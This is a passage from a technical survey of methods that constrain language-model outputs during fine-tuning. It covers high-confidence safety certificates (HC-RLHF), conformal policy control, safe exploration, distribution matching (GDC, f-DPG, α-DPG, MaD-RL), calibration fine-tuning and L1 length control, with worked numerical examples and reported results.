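Hounie and colleagues observed these gains on test data but did not prove that the limits would hold there, and in two other experiments gains in training did not carry over to test data. When they trained Llama-7B on Safe RLHF's data, limits on every example changed the distribution of losses in training but left the test distribution almost unchanged. They then built the safety dataset described above, keeping only items that more than two annotators had judged unanimously. The 600 unsafe test prompts came from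 the same three categories of harm as the training prompts, and the researchers did not test jailbreaks. In the other experiment, which used preference pairs, the method ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than SimPO did, but no more test pairs.

### A certificate with a stated chance of error

A developer can instead test the finished model on prompts not used in training, and release it only if it passes by a large enough margin to allow for sampling error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, HC-RLHF, that includes this test. HC-RLHF follows the Seldonian framework (Thomas and colleagues, 2019), in which the developer defines unacceptable behaviour and chooses a probability $\delta$, and the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution must be at most $\delta$.

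HC-RLHF first sets aside some of the prompts. On the rest, it trains much as Safe RLHF does, but under a stricter constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation must stay within the limit, which makes the model more likely to pass the later test. The trained model then answers the $m$ prompts set aside, and the cost model scores the answers. From their average $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $s$, the program calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

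$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 when $\delta$ is 10% and $m$ is large. If $U$ is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep the old model or collect more data. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost in the test is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 2.

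| Test answers | $\delta$ | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | +0.03 | No solution found |
| 1,600 | 10% | −0.04 | Model returned |
| 1,600 | 1% | +0.02 | No solution found |

A rejected model may still be acceptable, because the algorithm also rejects models when there is too little evidence. The test prompts have to be separate from the training prompts. Training favours whatever scores well on its own prompts, so reusing those prompts for the test would make the bound too optimistic.

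The probability $\delta$ applies to the whole procedure, not to the models that pass. If training always produced models slightly above the limit, a test with $\delta = 10\%$ would pass almost 10% of them, all of which would break the limit. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer trained five such models and gave each a fresh test, the chance that at least one would pass could approach 41%.

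### What the certificate assumes

The bound applies to the average score from a learned cost model, so it does not cover harm that the cost model misses. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. A certified average below zero therefore does not correspond to any particular share of harmful answers.

The proof also assumes that the average test score is normally distributed. This is usually a good approximation for large samples, but it can be badly wrong when harm is rare and severe. Suppose 999 answers in 1,000 have a harm score of −0.5 and the remaining one has a score of 1,000. The true average is +0.5, but a test of 400 answers has a 67% chance of missing the severe one. If it does, every score is −0.5, the standard deviation is zero, and the model passes. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu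 and colleagues offer as an alternative, requires only that the range of possible scores is known. In this example it would add about 54 to the test average, so the model would fail.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

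In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and $\delta = 10\%$, every model that HC-RLHF returned met the limit. Every trained model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a model that broke the limit. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B once for each of five limits on the average cost. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

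GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 55% of the comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30%, and on harmlessness it won 46% and lost 29%. The stricter constraint in training may have produced this improvement, though ordinary variation between training runs could also have contributed. The safety test cannot have contributed because it does not change the model.

### Limiting the departure from a safe model

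HC-RLHF accepts or rejects a finished model. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate how far a new model may depart from an older one that is already safe enough. Their method works when the model answers, whatever training produced it. It caps the new model's probability for each answer at $b$ times the safe model's probability, then rescales:

$$\pi_b(y \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x),\; b\,\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(y \mid x)\}$$

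Suppose a prompt has one harmless and one harmful answer. The safe model gives the harmful answer 5% of the time, and the new model gives it 40% of the time. If $b$ is below 0.63, the result matches the safe model, and if $b$ is 8 or above, it matches the new model. At $b = 1.33$, the harmful answer appears 10% of the time. One way to achieve this is rejection sampling, in which the new model drafts answers until the program accepts one. The program accepts every harmless draft but only one in six harmful drafts.

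To choose $b$, a developer needs a record of the safe model's answers and the loss from each. The program reweights each loss according to how likely $\pi_b$ is to give that answer. It adds an allowance for one new answer with the worst possible loss, then raises $b$ from its safest value while the total stays within the user's tolerance.

Prinster and colleagues prove that if the tolerance is $a$ and losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss is at most $a + \max(a, B-a)\,\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the relative change in the chosen $b$ when one recorded answer is replaced. With a tolerance of 10%, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 11.8%. The expected loss is an average over possible records as well as prompts, so one unlucky record could still leave the model well above the tolerance. The theorem does not give the probability of this, whereas HC-RLHF caps the chance of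 exceeding the limit.

The guarantee holds only if there is a safe model whose true average loss is within the tolerance, the losses are accurate, and the distribution of prompts stays the same. It covers only exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

In the language-model test, a 14-million-parameter model proposed sequences of 32 symbols as a stand-in for designing biological molecules, a task far from ordinary conversation. The researchers retrained the model with DPO after each round. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept that share near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Prinster and colleagues also tested medical question answering, but with a related method that filters false claims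 out of finished answers.

### Staying within the limit throughout training

With a moving multiplier, a model that ends up within the limit may have spent much of its training outside it. That matters if people have to read the harmful answers to rate them, or if a developer deploys an intermediate version. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version that produces answers during training to meet the limit on average, which it calls safe exploration.

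The method has no reward model. It makes small random changes to the model's parameters and asks raters to compare the altered model's answers with the current model's, so the altered versions must meet the limit too. Raters also judge whether individual answers are acceptable. These judgements give an estimate of the margin, which is the distance between the current average and the limit.

Training maximises helpfulness plus $\eta \log(\text{margin})$, a logarithmic barrier like the one described earlier. The barrier gives the safety gradient a weight of $\eta$ divided by the margin. With $\eta = 0.05$, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 1 at a margin of 0.05. To allow for noisy ratings, the program uses an estimate near the bottom of the margin's plausible range. It also limits each update so that it doesn't reduce the margin by more than half.

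Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using existing reward and cost models to simulate the raters. They compared it with a method that uses a moving multiplier.

| | Moving multiplier | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Versions outside the limit | 43.5% | 0% |
| Smallest estimated margin | −0.51 | +0.025 |
| Final helpfulness (0 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.74 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so the cautious method achieved almost two thirds of the other method's improvement. The smallest margin, 0.025, is less than the standard error of about 0.05, so the estimate alone does not prove that this version was within the limit. However, the lowest of several hundred noisy estimates tends to be below the true value.

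The theorem does not cover this run either. It guarantees that all versions stay within the limit with probability at least $1 - T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is the chance of a bad estimate at each one. The experiment used 300 updates and a $\delta$ of 0.1, which makes this bound negative. A 95% guarantee over 300 updates would need a $\delta$ of about 0.00017, which would require wider safety margins or more ratings.

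The proof also assumes that the starting model is already within the limit, that raters' errors follow a known statistical pattern, and that the developer knows how sharply the model's behaviour can change with its parameters. As with HC-RLHF, the limit applies to an average over a fixed distribution of prompts.

The main practical obstacle is the number of ratings required. Chen and colleagues trained only eight parameters, added to a frozen model, but each run used about 157 million simulated ratings. In their analysis, one part of the required number grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so doubling the parameters would multiply that part by 32.

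## How can a model be trained to produce a specified mix of outputs?

Suppose a model should write half of its biographies about women. Training it to produce that mix needs a signal that either depends on how often the model already produces each kind of answer or contains the target probabilities.

### The closest distribution with the right shares

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). This method first determines the target distribution, then trains the model to match it.

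The developer starts by listing traits. For each trait $i$, a feature $\phi_i(y)$ is 1 if text $y$ has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu_i$ is the share of texts that should have it. Many distributions have the right shares. A model that alternated between one sentence about a woman and one about a man would meet a 50% target. GDC picks the distribution $q$ closest to the reference model:

$$\min_q \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\phi_i(y)] = \mu_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

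The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by a weight that depends only on the text's traits:

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\Big)$$

Suppose 10% of the reference model's texts have a trait and the developer wants 50%. If the probability of each text with the trait is multiplied by a weight $w = e^{\lambda}$ and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the new share is $0.1w/(0.1w + 0.9)$. This is 50% when $w = 9$, so $\lambda = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Each text with the trait becomes five times as likely, and every other text becomes 5/9 as likely. Two texts that both have the trait, or both lack it, keep the same relative probability, so the target distribution preserves the reference model's variety within each group. As the desired share approaches 100%, the weight grows without limit, and the target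 approaches the reference model's distribution with all texts lacking the trait removed.

When several traits overlap, the program finds the weights numerically. It samples a large batch of texts from the reference model, applies trial weights to them, and adjusts each $\lambda_i$ until the weighted share of texts with each trait matches the requested share. As in the one-shot constraint methods, this happens before the language model is trained.

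### Why a fixed reward does not stop at one half

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with reward maximisation. Maximising a fixed reward for each biography can't single out an even split, for the same reason that a fixed penalty without a KL term couldn't hold harmful answers at 5%.

With a KL penalty, the RLHF optimum has the same exponential form as GDC's target. In the 10% example, a reward of 1 for the trait and a $\beta$ of $1/2.20 = 0.455$ would give exactly 50%. However, someone would first have to do GDC's calculation to find that $\beta$. With several traits, they would also have to set the right reward for each one.

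### Distributional policy gradients

GDC's formula gives a relative probability for any text, but it can't write texts. To train a model that can, Khalifa and colleagues adapted the distributional policy gradient (DPG), an algorithm from 2019. DPG minimises the forward KL divergence, with the target first:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

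This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient in which the reward is $q(y)/\pi(y)$, the ratio of the target probability to the current one. Korbak and colleagues added a baseline, which is 1 for this ratio. In the example with a 50% target, if training changes only the share of texts with the trait, the rewards after subtracting the baseline are:

| Current share with the trait | Reward for a text with it | Reward for a text without it |
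|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4.00 | −0.44 |
| 25% | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.33 | +1.00 |

The reward for the same text shrinks as the model approaches the target and changes sign if the model overshoots. The average of $q/\pi$, the target probability divided by the model's, is always 1 over the model's own texts, so training cannot increase the average reward. DPG uses the update rule of reinforcement learning but has a different objective.

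The ratio can be very large for texts the model rarely writes, which makes the updates noisy. In the version by Khalifa and colleagues, a separate copy of the model writes the training texts, and the program replaces this copy only when the trained model has moved closer to the target. The baseline also reduces the noise. On a task that required the word "amazing", Korbak and colleagues used batches of 256 texts with the baseline and got the word into half of the outputs after a million samples. Without the baseline, the word never appeared in half of the outputs at the same batch size.

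### Requested and achieved shares in biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies the model generated were about women, which Naver Labs Europe's *Debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control* attributes to the training data, where most biographies were about men. One run set a target for gender alone, another set target shares for four professions at once, and others combined a gender target with a requirement that every biography be about someone in one profession.

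| Run | Trait | Requested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Gender and sports | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Gender and science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
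| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share moved toward its target, but the shares of rare traits remained well below theirs. Part of the gap may come from how the weights were calculated. The program stopped adjusting them once the squared error fell below 0.01, so with a single 50% target it could stop at a share of 40%. That tolerance could account for up to ten of the 13 missing points for women. It can't fully explain the science result, which was 20 points too low, so the model must also have failed to match the target set by the weights. Science biographies made up only 1.5% of the original output, so the model had few examples to learn from.

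In other tests, every text had to meet a requirement, such as a classifier rating it "very positive". An ordinary reward can express this kind of goal, so the researchers could compare GDC with PPO plus a KL penalty. Texts from the PPO-trained models met the requirements slightly more often, but of 10,000 produced for the "very positive" task, 4,418 were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and 3,560 were copies of another sentence. Texts from the GDC-trained models stayed much more varied, but some still broke the requirement at the end of training.

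### How the choice of divergence changes the result

DPG has the weaknesses of forward KL, but a developer can keep the same target and change the measure of distance from it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG, which works with a family of divergences. Each is defined by a convex function $f$, and the reward for a text $y$ is $-f'(\pi(y)/q(y))$.

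One member of the family is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their midpoint $m = (q + \pi)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(q, \pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, m)$$

It has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Total variation, another member of the family, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Each reward in the table has a constant subtracted so that it is zero when the policy matches the target.

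| Divergence | Reward | Target 10 times the policy's probability | Target one tenth of it | Target zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $q/\pi - 1$ | +9.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Reverse KL | $\log(q/\pi)$ | +2.3 | −2.3 | $-\infty$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big((1 + q/\pi)/2\big)$ | +0.85 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Total variation | ±0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL strongly rewards texts that the model produces too rarely, so the model covers more of the target, but a few such texts can dominate a batch. Reverse KL strongly penalises texts that the target makes unlikely, so the model concentrates on a high-probability part of the target. Jensen–Shannon gives moderate rewards and penalties. Total variation gives the same reward for small and large errors, so its updates stay noisy even when the model is close to the target.

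All of these divergences are smallest when the policy equals the target, so a perfect optimiser with a network of unlimited capacity would give the same result with each. Go and colleagues give two reasons why results differ in practice. When a network can't represent the target, each divergence favours a different approximation. Training also follows a different path under each divergence. In a test where the network could represent the target exactly, forward KL still lagged behind, and reverse KL lost diversity early on but recovered much of it later.

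Across the tasks tested, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, training on reverse KL tended to produce texts that met the requirement most often but varied least, and forward KL did the opposite. Jensen–Shannon balanced meeting the requirement against variety well in every comparison that covered both. When each text had to contain a given word, training on forward KL gave worse results than the alternatives, even as measured by forward KL. The differences persisted in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

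Training with a better divergence still did not produce the exact mix specified. In one task, a classifier scored how favourably GPT-2 wrote about religious groups, averaging 0.568 for Christians and 0.385 for Muslims. The researchers set 0.568 as the target for Muslims. On average, training raised the ratio of the Muslim score to the Christian score from 0.68 to 0.80, which closed less than two fifths of the gap to equal scores.

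### Keeping the mix of correct answers

For a reasoning model, the developer may want to remove wrong answers without changing the mix of right ones. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) define this target explicitly by taking the reference model's distribution, setting the probability of every wrong answer to zero, and rescaling the rest. Ordinary training with a verifiable reward and a KL penalty approaches the same target as the penalty's weight $\beta$ shrinks, but it does so by minimising reverse KL. They argue that the use of reverse KL, rather than the target itself, causes the loss of variety.

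Their method, α-DPG, uses a parameter $\alpha$ to move between forward KL (near 0) and reverse KL (near 1). The reward, before a cap on very large values, is

$$\left(\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1$$

Suppose the reference model finds a common proof 8% of the time and a rare one 2% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. The target is then 80% and 20%. If the policy has drifted to 95% for the common proof, 4% for the rare one and 1% for wrong answers, the rewards are:

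| $\alpha$ | Common proof | Rare proof | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | +4.00 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | +1.24 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0002 | +0.0016 | −1 |

When $\alpha$ is 0.999, the rewards for the two proofs are almost equal, so training does little except discourage wrong answers. At lower values of $\alpha$, training also restores the rare proof.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. They tested it on 200 problems, with 256 attempts at each. The last column gives the entropy of the lemmas used in the proofs, which is higher when a model uses more lemmas and spreads its use more evenly among them.

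| Training | Success on a single attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
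| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a KL penalty succeeded more often than the starting model on a single attempt, but solved 11 fewer problems when both had 256 attempts. α-DPG with $\alpha = 0.25$ solved four more problems than the starting model and also improved on single attempts. It had the best coverage of any method in the comparison.

These results are weaker evidence about what caused the loss of variety. The GRPO run that lost the most coverage had no KL penalty, so its target wasn't the filtered distribution. GRPO with a penalty of 0.1 minimizes reverse KL to nearly the same target as α-DPG, and it solved only three fewer problems than the $\alpha = 0.25$ model. Small differences may be noise, since one problem is half a percentage point on this test and coverage fell from 86.0% to 81.5% between $\alpha = 0.96$ and $\alpha = 0.97$. The experiments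 covered only one model and one kind of task.

### MaD-RL: counting categories in a rollout group

Filtering keeps whatever mix of outputs the reference model had. MaD-RL, a method developed at Meta (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), lets the developer choose the mix and combine it with a reward for correct answers. It requires only a program that assigns each answer to a category, such as the language a solution is written in.

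MaD-RL builds on GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt. It compares each category's share of the group, $\hat{p}_k$, with its target, $q_k$. An answer gets a higher reward if its category is below target and a lower one if it is above. GAPO, a 2025 method, did this for even mixes using the reward $1/K - \hat{p}_k$, where $K$ is the number of categories. Kulkarni and colleagues show that GAPO's rule corresponds to minimising the squared error between the shares and an even target. They extend the rule to any target and derive similar rewards for three other divergences.

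Suppose the target is 20% for each of five languages, and a group of ten answers contains five in English, two in Chinese and one each in Spanish, Hindi and French.

| Divergence | Reward for category $k$ | English (50%) | Chinese (20%) | Each of the others (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $q_k - \hat{p}_k$ | −0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Forward KL | $q_k/\hat{p}_k - 1$ | −0.60 | 0 | +1.00 |
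| Reverse KL | $\log(q_k/\hat{p}_k)$ | −0.92 | 0 | +0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big((1 + q_k/\hat{p}_k)/2\big)$ | −0.18 | 0 | +0.20 |

The program then combines the category reward with a correctness reward. In the additive version, the total is $\alpha$ times the correctness reward plus $(1 - \alpha)$ times the category reward. (This $\alpha$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the one in α-DPG.) With forward KL and $\alpha = 0.8$, a correct English answer receives a reward of $0.8 - 0.12 = 0.68$ and a correct Spanish answer receives 1.

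Suppose that four of the five English answers are correct, one of the two Chinese answers is correct, the Spanish and French answers are correct, and the Hindi answer is wrong. The mean reward is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so GRPO's advantages are:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| English, correct (four answers) | 0.68 | +0.32 |
| English, wrong | −0.12 | −1.81 |
| Chinese, correct | 0.80 | +0.64 |
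| Chinese, wrong | 0.00 | −1.49 |
| Spanish or French, correct | 1.00 | +1.17 |
| Hindi, wrong | 0.20 | −0.96 |

Training reinforces a correct Spanish answer almost four times as strongly as a correct English one. It also discourages the wrong Hindi answer, even though Hindi is underrepresented, because correctness carries more weight. Over many groups, this can keep a language below its target share if the model makes more mistakes in it. An alternative version, the gated reward, adjusts only the rewards of correct answers, so a wrong Hindi answer would receive no reward.

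### Tests with five languages

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the category rewards without a correctness reward. They asked Qwen3-4B to name one of five valid options, such as the five oceans. On new topics, training with forward KL gave an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.047 from an even mix, compared with 0.090 for squared error. A perfect model would still have scored about 0.017, because small samples vary. When the prompt no longer listed the options, the divergences rose to 0.141 and 0.205, and at least a tenth of answers fell outside the valid set.

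In the main experiments, models were trained to write mathematics solutions in a mix of English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French, and programs in a mix of Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript. The prompts didn't name a language, so the mix had to come from training. One target gave each language 20% of the outputs. The other, the peaked target, excluded English and Chinese for mathematics, and Python and C++ for programs, and gave each remaining language a third.

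By default, the model solved almost every mathematics problem in English and wrote almost every program in Python, so some languages would never have appeared in a rollout group. Fine-tuning it first on correct solutions in all five languages brought it close to an even mix. Training for correctness alone then undid this, and the model concentrated on Chinese for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, on Spanish for the harder MATH problems, and on Python for programming.

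MaD-RL kept the mix close to even. In mathematics, the median divergence was below 0.008 for every version of the reward, and below 0.005 on GSM8K. A divergence of 0.005 roughly corresponds to one language at 26%, another at 14% and the other three at 20% each. Since the model started near an even mix, this shows that MaD-RL can preserve a mix while accuracy improves. The peaked target tests whether it can create a different mix.

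| Task | Accuracy, correctness-only training | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Divergence from peaked target, reverse KL | Divergence from peaked target, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.0064 | 0.0218 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.0065 | 0.0291 |
| Programming | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.0059 | 0.0949 |

If the only error were answers in excluded languages, a divergence of 0.0059 would mean that about 2% of programs were in Python or C++, while 0.0949 would mean about 25%. The reward formulas may explain why squared error does badly here. When an excluded language falls to 5% of answers, its squared-error reward is only −0.05, and the penalty keeps shrinking as the language becomes rarer. The forward KL reward stays at −1 and the Jensen–Shannon reward at −0.35. Reverse KL would give an infinite penalty, so the researchers replaced the zero targets with very small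 positive ones.

Of the divergences tested, forward KL matched the target best in the test without a correctness reward, but reverse KL had the lowest median in five of the six combinations of task and target when correctness was also rewarded. The mixing weight mattered about as much as the choice of divergence, so a developer would have to tune both.

MaD-RL's accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than that of correctness-only training. Part of this gap comes from the target, since the peaked programming mix excludes the model's strongest languages. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, MaD-RL ranged from 0.2 points worse to 10.4 points better. Accuracy often improved in the weaker languages. On GSM8K, accuracy in Hindi rose from 60.5% to between 65.9% and 70.6%, depending on the reward and target. But the model selects which problems to answer in Hindi, so it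 may have used Hindi mostly for easier ones.

### Categories that vanish

In some runs, a language that should have had a substantial share fell below 2% of answers. GRPO learns only from the answers it samples, so it can't reward a language that appears in none of them. These experiments sampled answers in groups of 16, and at that size a language with a 2% share is missing from about 72% of groups.

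The forward KL reward should grow without limit as a category becomes rarer, but measuring the category's frequency within a group caps it. One answer is 6.25% of a group of 16, so with a 20% target the reward can't exceed $0.2/0.0625 - 1 = 2.2$. If every answer in a group is in the same language, they all receive the same category reward, and subtracting the group average cancels it. The KL penalty towards the starting model still applies, but it uses reverse KL, which only lightly penalises dropping a category.

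Kulkarni and colleagues also describe counting categories across a whole batch of prompts. This would make the measured shares less noisy, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because if every answer in a group were in the same language, they would all still get the same category reward. The initial fine-tuning makes every language available at the start but doesn't guarantee that they will all stay available.

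### Calibration fine-tuning: supervising the probabilities

Supervised training avoids this problem because its examples come from the target distribution instead of from the model. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) call their version calibration fine-tuning. "Calibration" here means that the model's outputs follow a requested distribution, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. They trained models on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread.

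In the soft-target version, a program lists the possible answers with their probabilities and works out how likely each next token should be. Suppose the request is for a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and the model writes one digit per token. Four of the twelve answers begin with "1", so the first token should be "1" with probability 4/12, and each digit from 2 to 9 should have probability 1/12. After "1", the model should stop, write "0", write "1" or write "2", each with probability 1/4. Training minimises the forward KL divergence between these probabilities and the model's own at each step:

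$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid \text{text so far}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \text{text so far})\big)$$

In the hard-target version, a program draws numbers from the distribution and the model trains on them as if they were correct answers. Over many draws, this moves the model towards the same probabilities, but each example carries less information. Training ran for 1,988 steps in the hard-target version and 189 in the soft-target one.

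Researchers trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families, including weighted coin flips and mixtures with four peaks. To measure the error, they drew 1,000 numbers for each request, sorted them, and calculated their average distance from where the target distribution would place them. Both versions of the training typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four. When the requests were reworded in four new ways, the trained models' worst result was still better than the original model's best.

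When the probability of each output is specified, a random-number generator can sample from the distribution exactly and uses less compute. Calibration fine-tuning is more useful for requests such as "name a random city", where it is hard to list every valid answer with its probability.

### Transfer to requests without a stated distribution

Baldelli and colleagues tested this with 102 requests for random names, foods, landmarks and similar things, none of which appeared in training. They counted how many first tokens were needed to cover 90% of the model's probability and how many of 100 answers were distinct. They also used NoveltyBench, a benchmark that rewards answers that are both different and useful. Each cell lists results for the original model, soft targets and hard targets, in that order.

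| Model | First tokens covering 90% | Distinct answers | NoveltyBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 / 536 / 194 | 11% / 49% / 36% | 3.39 / 4.10 / 3.85 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 / 63 / 39 | 6% / 40% / 30% | 2.27 / 2.86 / 2.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 / 289 / 212 | 36% / 73% / 77% | 3.79 / 2.18 / 2.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 / 86 / 79 | 36% / 19% / 18% | 3.39 / 3.13 / 3.18 |

Training on random numbers significantly raised the share of distinct answers in ordinary language for eight of the 12 models, and NoveltyBench utility also rose for eight. But variety at the first token doesn't guarantee variety in whole answers, as the Llama result shows. GPT-OSS-20B became more varied but less useful, and most models became worse at grade-school arithmetic.

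A request for a random city doesn't specify a distribution, so more varied answers don't show that the model meets a target. In a better test, models were asked to write medical multiple-choice questions and spread the correct answers roughly evenly over positions A to D. With soft targets, Qwen3-14B's total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.28 to 0.18, so 18% of the correct answers would still have to move to make the spread even. For GPT-OSS-20B, the distance fell from 0.17 to 0.06 among correctly formatted questions, but the model produced far fewer of those after training.

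## Can one model follow a number stated in the prompt?

Most of the methods so far fix the target before training, so a new target means a new training run. LACONIC, for example, needed a separate model for each length budget. A user may prefer to put the number in the prompt, such as 500 tokens of reasoning or answers that are right at least 90% of the time. Developers can train for this by varying the number from prompt to prompt and calculating the reward from it. Length suits this approach because a program can count the tokens in every answer. Accuracy is harder, partly because it has to be measured over many answers and partly because ordinary GRPO removes most of the information about the requested number.

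### L1: a requested number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, introduced length controlled policy optimisation. They took about 40,000 mathematics problems and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each, drawing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. If the prompt asks for $n$ tokens and the answer has $L$, the reward is

$$r = a - \alpha\,|n - L|$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. Suppose the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens. A right answer of exactly that length earns 1, a right answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.85, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0. A right answer would have to miss the requested length by more than 3,333 tokens to score below a wrong one of perfect length. The penalty also applies to answers that are too short, so the resulting model, L1-Exact, learns to keep reasoning even when it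 could stop early.

Training used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each rollout group's rewards. This isn't a problem here, because the requested number changes which answer scores best. If a group contains correct answers of 900 and 1,600 tokens, the shorter one scores higher when the requested length is 1,000 tokens, and the longer one scores higher when it is 1,500.

Many users want an upper limit instead of an exact length. For them, Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact further with a second reward:

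$$r = a \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(n - L) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a right answer exactly at the limit gets a reward of 0.5, one 1,000 tokens under it gets 0.8, and one 1,000 tokens over it gets 0.2. Wrong answers get nothing, so a right answer slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one within it. This second model, L1-Max, therefore has a soft limit, which it can exceed for a lower reward.

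### How closely L1 follows the request

Both models started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, the small reasoning model also used for LACONIC. The researchers tested requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens and measured L1-Exact's error in two ways. The average error compares the mean length with the request, so answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. Long and short answers do not cancel out in the root-mean-square error. The last two columns show results for a version of L1-Exact trained for another 500 steps.

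| Test questions | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average error, longer training | Root-mean-square error, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| Other reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

Aggarwal and Welleck emphasise the 3% figure. When a prompt requests 1,000 tokens, the average length of mathematics answers is within about 30 tokens of the target, but a user who sends one request will typically get an answer that misses by about 180.

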